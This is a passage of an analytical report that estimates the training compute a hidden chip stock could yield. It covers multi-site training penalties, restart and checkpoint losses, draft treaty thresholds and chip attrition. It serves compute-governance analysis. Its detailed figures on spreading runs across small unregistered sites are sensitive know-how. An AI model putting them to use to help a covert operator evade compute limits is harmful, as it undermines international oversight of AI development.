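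In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) avoid this traffic by dividing the model's layers into blocks and giving each block its own training task. Each block learns to recover the correct answer from a version with random noise added, and the amount of noise differs between blocks. No signal has to pass between blocks during training, so a site can train one block without storing the others. Sites with the same block average their updates. In use, the blocks run in sequence, from the noisiest stage to the cleanest.

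In a test on Wikipedia text, a model with three blocks of four layers reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for a conventionally trained one. Dividing the same number of layers into more, smaller blocks gave worse results, which limits how little memory a site can have. All of these models, including the conventional one, were small. Until someone trains a large model this way, an estimate should assume that every site holds a full copy of the model and leave out chips at sites too small to hold one.

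## How much compute is lost when training is spread across sites

Spreading a run over several sites loses compute in two ways. Chips wait for updates, which lowers utilization. Copies of the model also diverge, which lowers the single-site equivalent compute but not utilization. The best evidence on waiting comes from runs over the internet, and the best evidence on divergence comes from controlled experiments.

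### Time spent waiting

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. After every 38 minutes of computing, the servers spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 82% of the time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a model seven times as large. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s, computed for 20 minutes (30 local steps) and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. Their connections provided at most 0.5 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.11 Gbit/s for uploads. They used SparseLoCo, which compressed the updates 146-fold.

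The 94.5% is not utilization, which was much lower. In each 20-minute period, a participant processed 30 batches of 192 passages with 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, this takes 5.1e18 FLOP, about 24% of what eight B200s could do in that time at their 16-bit peak. Including the time spent on exchanges, utilization was between 22% and 23%. It was lower for participants who used more than eight chips.

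Without compression, a project can get the same result with faster connections. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated a 405-billion-parameter model trained across sites with plain DiLoCo and 100 local steps. A connection of 7.5 Gbit/s kept the chips computing 80% of the time, and 34 Gbit/s raised this to 95%. Ordinary data parallelism needed 222 Gbit/s to reach 80% and 324 Gbit/s to reach 95%.

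A project with competent engineers therefore loses about 5% of its training time to waiting, or up to 20% if it uses simpler methods. In the example, a 5% loss would reduce utilization from 35% to 33%.

### Learning lost per operation

Charles and colleagues, a Google team, also ran the most careful measurements of the learning loss. They trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo, using one, two, four or eight copies of the model to represent sites. Models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter for nearly all sizes, and the copies exchanged updates every 30 steps. The team tuned the settings separately for each method in models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. It calculated communication times separately, so the differences in loss reflect only what the models learned.

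To turn a difference in loss into a discount, an analyst needs to know how much compute it takes to reduce the loss. For ordinary training, Charles and colleagues fitted the formula

loss ≈ 18.1 × parameters^(−0.0953).

The amount of training text grew in proportion to the model's size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. Loss therefore fell in proportion to compute^(−0.048), which means that a 1% higher loss is equivalent to training with about 19% less compute. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training and the discount this formula implies.

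| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% (9%) | +1.5% (26%) | +3.1% (47%) |
| 550 million | +0.2% (3%) | +0.7% (14%) | +1.7% (30%) |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% (none) | +0.3% (5%) | +1.1% (20%) |
| 10 billion | −0.2% (none) | +0.3% (6%) | not tested |

The penalty rises with the number of model copies and shrinks as models grow. With two copies, the larger models performed slightly better than with ordinary training. This gain comes from the outer optimizer, since DiLoCo with a single copy also outperformed ordinary training at every size. A project at one site could use an outer optimizer too, but most known models come from ordinary training, so ordinary training is the right baseline for comparing a hidden model with them.

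Training across sites may waste more compute on larger models than the fitted formulas suggest. The formulas predict that training with four copies would reach a lower loss than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but the measured loss was still 0.3% higher, the same gap as at 2.4 billion. This may be because the team used predicted settings for its largest models instead of tuning them. The same percentage increase in loss also corresponds to more wasted compute as models grow. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, the loss fell more slowly than the formula predicts, and at that rate a 1% higher loss is equivalent to losing about 25% of the compute.

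The number of local steps mattered less than the number of copies. Charles and colleagues tried values from 1 to 300. Exchanging after every step gave the worst results, presumably because the outer optimizer works badly on such short intervals. With more than one step, the loss rose slightly as the number of local steps increased, and it rose less in larger models. The pattern also held when they trained on 4 or 16 times as much text per parameter, with up to four copies. This matters for small sites, which can hold only small models and would have to train them on more text.

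Epoch AI used the same study to estimate how much compute would be lost with many more copies. It interprets the results to mean that going from one copy to eight is like dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times the compute of a single site. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. At 2.4 billion parameters, the measured gap between one copy and eight corresponds to a factor of about 1.4, so the extrapolation may overstate the loss for large models.

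Google's later tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found almost no penalty with eight copies of the model. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters matched ordinary training, as did two mixture-of-experts models with about 3 and 4 billion active parameters. The longest test trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, or 3e22 FLOP. That model averaged 69.8% on seven text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and 58.8% on seven vision benchmarks, compared with 58.7%.

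Benchmark scores, however, are too imprecise to reveal a small loss of compute. In the same paper, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with a twentieth of the compute scored only ten points lower on the text benchmarks. One point therefore corresponds to roughly a third more compute, and chance alone can move an average by a few tenths of a point. The tests rule out a large loss with eight copies, but a 10% loss would be hard to detect.

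### The record of real runs

Lidin and colleagues tested their model and five others on the same seven benchmarks. The table shows each model's average score and its training compute, estimated with the 6-FLOP rule.

| Model | Trained | FLOP | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 6.0e22 | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | in one cluster | 8.4e22 | 61.3% |
| Consilience 40B | over the internet | 2.9e23 | 49.0% |
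| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 4.8e23 | 69.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | in one cluster | 5.5e23 | 69.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | in one cluster | 8.4e23 | 71.3% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, which had slightly more compute, so the comparison implies that the learning loss with an average of 17 copies was close to zero. But Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison is not controlled. Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, and training datasets have improved since then. Covenant-72B also finished its training on higher-quality text, more than a quarter of it instructions, which tends to raise benchmark scores. If its data gave it the same advantage over K2 as 50% more compute, the learning loss would actually be about a quarter.

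Fewer participants than expected contributed to the run, so the team had to stretch its schedule for shrinking the training steps. Late in the run, progress stalled until the team reduced the outer optimizer's step size from 1 to 0.65. A project attempting a much larger run for the first time would probably have similar problems.

The Consilience run used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven benchmarks. On one of them, a multiple-choice test with four options, it scored no better than guessing. Consilience used a different method from DiLoCo, with participants exchanging compressed updates after every step, so its result is only weak evidence about DiLoCo. But an average that included only successful runs would overstate how reliable training over the internet has been.

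*Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a later run with a larger model, of 100 billion parameters, whose layers the company Macrocosmos split among single A100s in five US data centers. Compressing the data passed between layers 64-fold let the chips train about 65% as fast as they would have side by side. Macrocosmos stopped the run after 1.1 billion tokens to save money, having used about 6.6e20 FLOP, less than 1/700 of the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The run shows that training with layers split between sites can be tolerably fast, but it was far too short to show how good the finished model would be.

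BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B had committed to training a model more than ten times larger. If that run succeeds, it will be much better evidence than anything above.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and the machines doing this can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 drew on more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. The learning losses measured for pretraining don't apply to this stage.

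### How far behind the largest runs?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest ordinary runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. Since 2020, the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the largest ordinary runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

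Epoch AI doubts that internet training networks can keep growing at their current pace, because someone has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could reach 3e27 FLOP. Based on these two cases, Epoch AI thinks that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would allow three to six more years of growth at the current pace. It does not expect them to catch up this decade.

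Recent growth has been slower than the trend. Covenant-72B took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, which is growth of roughly fivefold a year. If the largest ordinary runs also kept growing fivefold a year, they now use around 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Even a publicly documented run on donated chips is planned to use five times Covenant-72B's total. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the start of that run, which would take 2.5e24 FLOP to train a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

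This gap is due more to who owned the chips than to the limits of the method. Start-ups and volunteers had to assemble their hardware a few servers at a time, whereas a state with a hidden stock already has it. The 10,000 H100s in the example would perform 4.8e23 FLOP in less than two days, and 200 times as much in a year. Any estimate for a run of that size across sites therefore extrapolates far beyond what anyone has tried.

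### Does this undermine limits on compute?

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study for MIRI, Rahman (2026) estimates that spreading a 1e25-FLOP run over many small sites takes about three times as much hardware as training at one site. The efficiency penalties used in this estimate come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model.

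MIRI has changed its draft treaty in response. The draft originally limited unregistered clusters only by computing speed, to the equivalent of 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the draft now also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This normally limits models trained across unregistered clusters to about 80 billion parameters, whatever chips the clusters use. MIRI expects the change to nearly double the cost of training across unregistered clusters.

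*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distributed training among the main threats to governing AI through compute. Epoch AI expects distributed training to set a lower bound on the models that regulation can reach, if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centers.

Other researchers think the approach is too inefficient to matter. Cruz recalls a leading researcher saying in a debate that pretraining across scattered machines is "like fighting gravity", and says many in the field agree. Cruz disagrees when the method is splitting a model's layers, which is Macrocosmos's own approach, but sees diminishing returns from DiLoCo and similar methods beyond a couple of dozen sites.

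Much of the disagreement comes from measuring against different targets. Scattered chips are a poor way to match the leading AI companies, whose training runs keep growing and who can build large data centers openly. A treaty limit, by contrast, doesn't grow. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the 1e24 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, and a project that loses two thirds of its learning to inefficiency still breaks the limit once it has performed 1e24 operations. Inefficiency therefore offers little protection when the limit is that low. It offers more against a state that wants a model close to the best in the world, because that state would have to hide several times as many chips.

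### Discounts to use

The values below are judgments based on this evidence. They cover only the learning loss, so an analyst should lower utilization separately to account for time spent waiting. The fourth column applies the range to the 9.8e25 FLOP that the example stock performs in a year.

| Sites | Central discount | Range | Single-site equivalent (FLOP) | How far beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
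| 2 to 8 large | 10% | 0–25% | 7.4e25 to 9.8e25 | Controlled tests cover these numbers of copies, but with at most 10 billion parameters and about 1/3,000 of the compute |
| 20 to 50 medium | 30% | 10–50% | 4.9e25 to 8.8e25 | One good run with about 17 copies and 1/200 of the compute, without a controlled comparison |
| 100 to 500 small | 65% | 40–85% | 1.5e25 to 5.9e25 | No large run has come near this many copies, so the values are extrapolations |

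For a few large sites, the top of the range is close to the penalty for training eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, under the harsher conversion. The central value is lower because the penalty is smaller for larger models. Sites joined by dedicated fiber need no discount.

Epoch AI's rule gives a loss of 44% at 20 copies and 53% at 50, while Covenant-72B showed no visible loss at 17. The central value for the loss across dozens of sites lies between these results. If the example stock were spread over 30 sites and lost 5% of its time to waiting, it would perform 9.3e25 FLOP in a year, but the model would be about as good as one trained with 6.5e25 FLOP at a single site.

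For hundreds of sites, Epoch AI's rule gives a loss of between 59% and 70%, and Rahman's factor of three corresponds to 67%. The estimates agree but are not independent, because both rely on Charles and colleagues' experiments. Neither includes the effect of limited memory on model size. If the 10,000 chips were spread over 500 sites, each site's 20 H100s could hold a model of at most 100 billion parameters. Using a year of the chips' computation to train a model that small would take 160 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The extra text would improve the model less than the same compute would improve a larger one.

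## Time lost to failures and restarts

At the failure rate Meta recorded in 2024, a single H100 would interrupt a training run about once every six years, so a run on 10,000 H100s would stop several times a day. The example accounts for this with an availability of 90%, meaning the run makes lasting progress during 90% of calendar time.

### How one chip stops the others

If one chip fails in ordinary training, the exchange of gradients at the end of the step cannot finish and the other chips wait. Most training software cannot drop a chip and carry on, so the operator has to restart the whole run from its last saved state. Recovery has four stages:

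1. **Detection.** Most crashes produce an error message within about a minute. A chip can also hang silently, and according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, standard software then waits 30 or 60 minutes before giving up.
2. **Replacement.** ByteDance's engineers needed 2 to 15 minutes to find the faulty machine when the error was clear. One hang took them more than an hour and a half.
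3. **Reloading.** The machines reconnect and load the saved state. This took 33 minutes on average for Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model trained on 480 B200s in South Korea, as Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports. Each save was about 1.3 terabytes.
4. **Repetition.** The chips redo the work they had done since the last save.

### How often runs stop

The best-known record of training failures is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. Training of the largest model, on up to 16,384 H100s, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software, and the other 419 were unexpected.

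| Cause | Unexpected stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU problems | 48 | 11% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of servers | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

Meta's own table gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35%.

If all 16,384 chips ran throughout, they ran for a total of 21 million chip-hours, or about 50,000 per unexpected stop. Most failures affect a single machine, so the number of stops should grow in proportion to the number of chips. At Meta's rate, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every 5 hours, and one on 100,000 chips about every half hour. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites a similar estimate for 100,000 chips from network link failures alone, even if each link lasts five years on average.

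Other clusters have had very different rates. The table converts figures from Lablup, Wan and colleagues, *TrainMover* (2024), and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) to the same unit.

| Run | Chips | Chip-hours per unplanned stop | Time between stops with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 8,000 | 50 minutes |
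| Solar Open | 480 | 27,000 | 2.7 hours |
| Meta, largest cluster | about 100,000 | 30,000 | 3 hours |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 51,000 | 5 hours |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 83,000 | 8 hours |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 130,000 | 13 hours |

The teams did not all count stops the same way. The ByteDance figure, for instance, covers only incidents that its recovery system resolved. Even so, the Llama 3 rate is in the middle of the range and is a reasonable default for H100s.

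### How often to save

Saving often takes up training time, while saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive the best compromise, which J. W. Young first published in 1974. They start from the time lost per failure:

**lost time = (F ÷ C) × S + C ÷ 2 + R**

Here *F* is the average time between failures, *C* the interval between saves, *S* the time that training pauses for each save, and *R* the restart time. The first term is the number of saves between two failures multiplied by the length of each pause. The second is the work to repeat, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when its derivative with respect to *C*, −FS/C² + 1/2, is zero, which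 gives Young's formula:

**C = √(2 × S × F)**

For 10,000 chips, *F* is 300 minutes. With a 1-minute save and a 10-minute restart, the best interval is √600, or about 25 minutes. In 300 minutes of running, the chips spend about 12 minutes on saves. After the failure, they need 10 minutes to restart and 12 to repeat lost work. The project therefore gets 288 minutes of progress out of 322, a loss of about 11%.

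The interval between saves does not have to be exact. For most of Solar Open's training, its operators saved every 134 minutes, three times the optimal interval. Saves and repeated work took up 2.2% of the time, when they would have taken up 1.3% at the optimal interval.

Shortening the pause helps more. A chip can copy its state to the server's memory and resume training while the server writes the copy to storage. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, reports pauses of 2 to 4 seconds. ByteDance reduced its pauses to less than a twentieth of a second. The next table assumes the Llama 3 failure rate and a 10-minute restart.

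| Chips | Time between stops | Best interval with 1-minute saves | Availability with 1-minute saves | Availability with 3-second saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 77 minutes | 97% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 25 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 60% | 71% |

With 100,000 chips, even instant saves would leave a 10-minute restart after every 30 minutes of running.

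### What large runs have achieved

Meta reported an availability of more than 90% for Llama 3, and Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% for the later job on about 32,000 GPUs. ByteDance had an availability of up to 97% in a three-month run on 9,600 chips of the H100's generation. Availability slipped late in the run, when engineers introduced new code for long passages and the hardware began to fail more often. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, keeps about four spare machines ready for every 1,000 in use. When the cause of a hang is unclear, it removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the faulty one. LongCat-Flash reached 98.5%, and its software handled all 20 faults without human help.

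Google's figures for productive time depend on how it is defined. *Gemini* (2023) reports that availability in Google's largest run rose from 85% to 97% after Google stopped relying on periodic saves to storage. The run described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) had hardware failures several times an hour, but it could continue with the remaining chips and lost only tens of seconds each time. Its chips were computing 93.4% of the time. However, about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or work that Google later discarded, so the equation should use about 89%, the share of time that produced progress Google kept.

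Meta lost more time at around 100,000 GPUs, where failures came every 18 minutes and restarts took 10, leaving 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues changed the software so that only the group of GPUs containing the fault had to restart while the others kept training. This shortened each interruption to about 3 minutes and raised availability to 80%.

### Errors that don't stop the run

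Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. When the chips in a training run combine their gradients, a single wrong result can spread to every copy of the model.

Google expected silent data corruption to affect its first Gemini run every week or two. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

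Testing chips before training catches only some of these faults. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught 70% of them, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training can bring out defects that did not appear in factory tests. Google therefore checks during training, by immediately repeating any step that looks suspicious. For Gemini 2.5, it repeated 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real corruption, which works out to about one corrupted step in 6,700.

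An error discovered late can waste far more time than a crash, because every save made after the error may contain it. The team then has to go back to a save from before the error, if it kept one. A team that found one such error a month, each two days after it occurred, would lose nearly 7% of the year.

### What a covert operator would do worse

A hidden project would have the same faults but fewer ways to deal with them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and that many of these failures required repair by the vendor. An operator without vendor support would lose some of those chips permanently. Repairs to the others could take longer, and without spares, a run that needs every chip would have to wait for them.

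Small stocks of spares run out quickly. The Solar Open cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use, but operators were often using the spares for other jobs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week, with four spares for 60 servers. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger jobs using failure data from a University of Illinois system and concluded that they would need 5% to 20% extra capacity. Spares also don't help if they cannot join the run. After one hardware replacement at the Solar Open cluster, missing software licenses kept servers out of use for hours.

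Secrecy also limits how many people can work on the project, and a small staff cannot watch a cluster around the clock. When Solar Open's operators restarted training by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours, but downtime could reach 53 hours after failures at night or on weekends. Automatic restarts had a median downtime of 1.9 hours, though only four succeeded. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) also describes restarting every interrupted run by hand, on a new cluster where faulty GPUs were more likely.

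Slow restarts reduce availability much less in a small cluster, because it stops less often. The 480 chips training Solar Open stopped about every 56 hours, so even with 3.3-hour restarts, availability would have been around 90%. If 10,000 chips stopped every 5 hours and also took 3.3 hours to restart, availability would be 56%. Large companies have had similarly low availability while still learning. *ReviveMoE* cites a survey in which failures took up 56% of the time Meta spent training its earlier model OPT-175B.

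Splitting a stock of chips among several sites can reduce the time lost to failures, just as using a smaller cluster can. If the other sites keep training when one drops out, the time lost depends on the number of chips per site rather than the total.

### Subtracting downtime twice

The Llama 3 report gives a utilization of 38% to 43%, which describes the speed while the chips were training, so an analyst should multiply it by availability to account for downtime. Other utilization figures already include downtime because they divide the useful operations by what the chips could have done in all the hours assigned to the project, including idle hours.

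If 10,000 H100s reach 40% utilization while running but are down 10% of the time, their utilization over total chip-hours is 36%. Multiplying that 36% by 90% counts the downtime twice, which gives 32% and makes the estimate of training compute 10% too low. At 70% availability, the same mistake makes the estimate 30% too low.

The analyst can check whether a source's figure includes downtime by comparing the source's chip-hours with the number of chips multiplied by the calendar time. If the two match, the figure includes downtime. DeepSeek's 35% probably leaves downtime out, while Reflection AI's average of 18% includes the slow periods after restarts.

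*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) defines "goodput" as the rate of useful progress, so a system with speed X that loses 10% of its time has a goodput of 0.9X. A goodput in tokens per second therefore already accounts for downtime, and reducing it again would count the same loss twice.

The effect of machines that slow down without failing belongs in the utilization figure. Lablup cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had such machines and took 35% longer on average. A utilization figure averaged over a long run includes this slowdown, but one from a short benchmark may miss it.

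### Availability values to use

These values are judgments for H100s in ordinary training, where one fault stops every chip at the site.

| Chips at one site | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 65% | 85% |

For 10,000 chips, the central value is close to what Young's formula gives with 1-minute saves, and Meta did at least as well in 2024 with more chips. Recovery software has improved since then, which should roughly make up for a skilled covert team's lack of support and spares. The low value corresponds to restarts of more than an hour and a half and suits a team that is inexperienced or restarts by hand. The high value matches ByteDance's best result.

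With the example's other values unchanged, 10,000 H100s would perform between 7.6e25 and 1.06e26 FLOP in a year, depending on availability. Availability thus matters less than utilization for a stock of this size, but the run would pass California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP only if availability were above about 92%.

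## How long the chips last without replacements

Availability accounts for the time a run loses while chips are out of service. Some chips fail permanently, and a state that cannot buy replacements has fewer working chips each year. These losses lower the first factor in the equation, the average number of working chips.

Claims about how long AI chips last range from one year to more than eight, partly because "lifetime" can mean three things:

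- **Physical lifetime** ends when a chip breaks and nobody can repair it.
- **Economic lifetime** ends when newer chips make it unprofitable to keep running.
- **Accounting lifetime** is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its books.

Only physical lifetime limits a state that cannot buy replacements. For such a state, the alternative to an old chip is no chip.

### Write-offs and obsolescence

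Between 2020 and 2024, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft lengthened the accounting lifetime of their servers from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research, a market research firm. Amazon went back to five years in January 2025. Its stated reason, quoted in *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned compilation of company filings, was the faster pace of technology, especially in AI, not broken chips.

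A longer accounting lifetime raises reported profits because each year carries less of the cost, and critics accused the companies of making their results look better this way. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an investment manager's view that the hardware is worthless in as little as three years. *Resetting GPU depreciation* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) argues that AI chips stay useful for much longer. Lenders to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, agreed to a six-year write-off, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The dispute is about how much money old chips will earn, so it is little help in estimating how many will still work.

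Economic lifetimes are also a poor guide to how long chips last. IFP finds that companies have used recent chip generations to train leading models for about four years before moving them to other work, and expects this period to shorten as Nvidia releases new chips more often. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has rented out A100s under contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. A state might end a training run early to switch to newer hardware, but only if it can get that hardware.

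### Where "three years" and "five years" come from

The claim that AI chips last one to three years goes back to one anonymous person. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* repeated a quote a pseudonymous investor posted on X, in which someone who was supposedly a principal architect at Alphabet said a heavily used chip would last one or two years, or three at most. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, thinks the quote came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews, which gives them a reason to sound certain.

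The five-year claim partly comes from the same person. According to *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, the architect expected heavy use to shorten a chip's life from five years to three. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* turned the five years into a maximum for lightly used chips. The figure may sound familiar because it is close to the accounting lifetimes. Industry sources in China told reporters that Nvidia chips generally run for two to five years before they need repair, which does not necessarily mean the chips are lost, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

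*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also uses a figure of about three years. It assumes that 30% of computing capacity wears out each year, based on Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. The paper states that these GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing.

The 2.8-year average cannot cover all of Titan's GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, in which a 30% annual failure rate would have produced more than 30,000 failures. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the Titan data, counts only 4,220 GPUs that failed at least once, out of 19,319. Over 100,000 GPU-years, that is about 4% a year. The average probably covers only the GPUs that failed, and the large majority did not.

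Titan's 4% depended on some maintenance. Oak Ridge had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once, and a state that could not do this would have lost more chips.

Goedecke cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs working at full load, and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired an A100 server. These statements show that chips can last that long, but not how many do. A company can also keep a server in use for years while replacing the chips inside it.

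### Why 9% a year is too high

Shilov also gives an attrition rate of 9% a year, which comes from Meta's record of training Llama 3. Faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory caused 220 unexpected stops in about 2,420 chip-years, or about 0.09 stops per chip-year.

Shilov multiplies the annual failure rate by three to get 27% of chips failing in three years. The correct figure at that rate is 24%, because fewer chips remain to fail each year.

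The larger problem is that this method counts every stop as a dead chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports interruptions, and a chip that interrupts a run can be back in use the same day. An H100 can replace a row of memory that has an uncorrectable error with a spare row. Other faults disappear after a reset. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's system for diagnosing broken machines, reports that many faults need only a technician to unplug a part and plug it back in. When a processor is suspect, Google's technicians first reseat it, then swap it, and only then replace the motherboard.

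The number of errors can also be far higher than the number of bad chips. In the University of Illinois system that Cui and colleagues studied, four GPUs produced all 38,905 of the memory errors that the chips failed to contain, and one GPU produced 99% of them.

The table applies the same arithmetic to several records. None of them gives the number of chips that the operator threw away.

| Record | What it counts | Yearly rate |
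|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, H100s | Stops due to GPU or memory faults | 9% |
| Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs | Stops due to GPU or memory faults | 3% |
| Titan | GPUs with at least one major failure | 4% |
| University of Illinois, A40s and A100s | GPUs with serious memory defects | under 1% |

The second row comes from Salpekar and colleagues, who attribute the fall in GPU faults partly to quick removal of faulty chips. A state with no replacements could not discard chips so readily. The Illinois rate counts only memory defects. Chips there also lost contact with their servers 31 times, but even if each case were another failed chip, the rate would be only about 2%. However, the chips were busy only about half the time and were mostly older models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s have memory errors about three times as often as A100s.

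A failure rate measured over a few weeks of training may not hold for a year. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s for 11 months. In the larger one, the failure rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days because of driver bugs, bad network links and new checks that revealed old faults. Although both clusters used the same chip model, Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger one, perhaps because it ran heavier workloads.

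### Age, heat and clock speed

Engineers usually divide a machine's life into three periods. Manufacturing defects cause many failures in the first weeks or months. A long period of occasional random failures follows, and then the failure rate rises as parts wear out.

In the Illinois data, most of the serious memory defects appeared while operators were still testing the system. A state that hides new chips should expect to lose some during installation, with no warranty to replace them. Chips with a year or two of use have passed this period of early failures, but they are closer to wearing out.

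One example of wear-out is the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs began failing in 2016, about four years after the machine started work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the failures to a corroding resistor on the GPUs' circuit boards. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) notes that both of the main failure types were signs of this fault. If this cheap part had not corroded, the processors might have run for years longer.

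Hotter GPUs failed sooner. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and GPUs in the top third of a cabinet did worse than those at the bottom. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the bottom third survived three years. After six years, more than 90% were left in the best positions within that third, but only a little over 60% in the worst. That is average attrition of just under 2% a year in the best positions and about 8% in the worst. Differences in cooling within one part of a cabinet therefore changed the attrition rate by more than the gap between most of the records in the table.

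Switching chips on and off also damages them, because their parts expand and contract as the temperature changes. Cui and colleagues name this as one reason GPUs lose contact with their servers. A long training run at constant load avoids most of this damage.

An operator can reduce heat by running the chips more slowly, and power falls faster than speed because a slower chip also needs less voltage. How much longer the chips would last is uncertain. If a 10% lower speed halved attrition from 9% to 4.5% a year, the operator would gain 7% over three years from having more working chips, less than the 10% it gave up. Over five years it would gain 11% and roughly break even, so slowing the chips to preserve them makes sense only for very long runs.

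### Everything around the chip

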